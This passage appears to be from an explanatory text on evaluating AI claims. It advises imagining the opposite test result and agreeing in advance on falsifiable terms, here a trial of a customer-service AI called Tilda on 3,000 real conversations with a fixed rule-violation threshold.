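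One way to catch this bias is to imagine the same test producing the opposite result. If Tilda had broken a rule in 200 of the 2,000 conversations, would the manager still have dismissed the test because the customers were simulated? If not, the real objection is to the result. The salesperson should answer the same question, since someone who now calls the simulation realistic might have called it unfair if Tilda had done badly.

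It also helps to say in advance what would change your mind. The key claim of Narayanan's talk on snake oil, for example, was that AI predicts social outcomes little better than manual scoring based on a few facts. Narayanan called this claim falsifiable in the slides and offered to revise it if contrary evidence appeared.

The manager and the salesperson could agree to test Tilda on 3,000 real conversations, with staff approving every refund, and to accept the claim of "fewer than 1 in 300" only if Tilda breaks a rule at most four times. If the true rate were 1 in 300, Tilda would have about a 3% chance of passing. They should write down these terms, and who will count the violations, before the trial starts.
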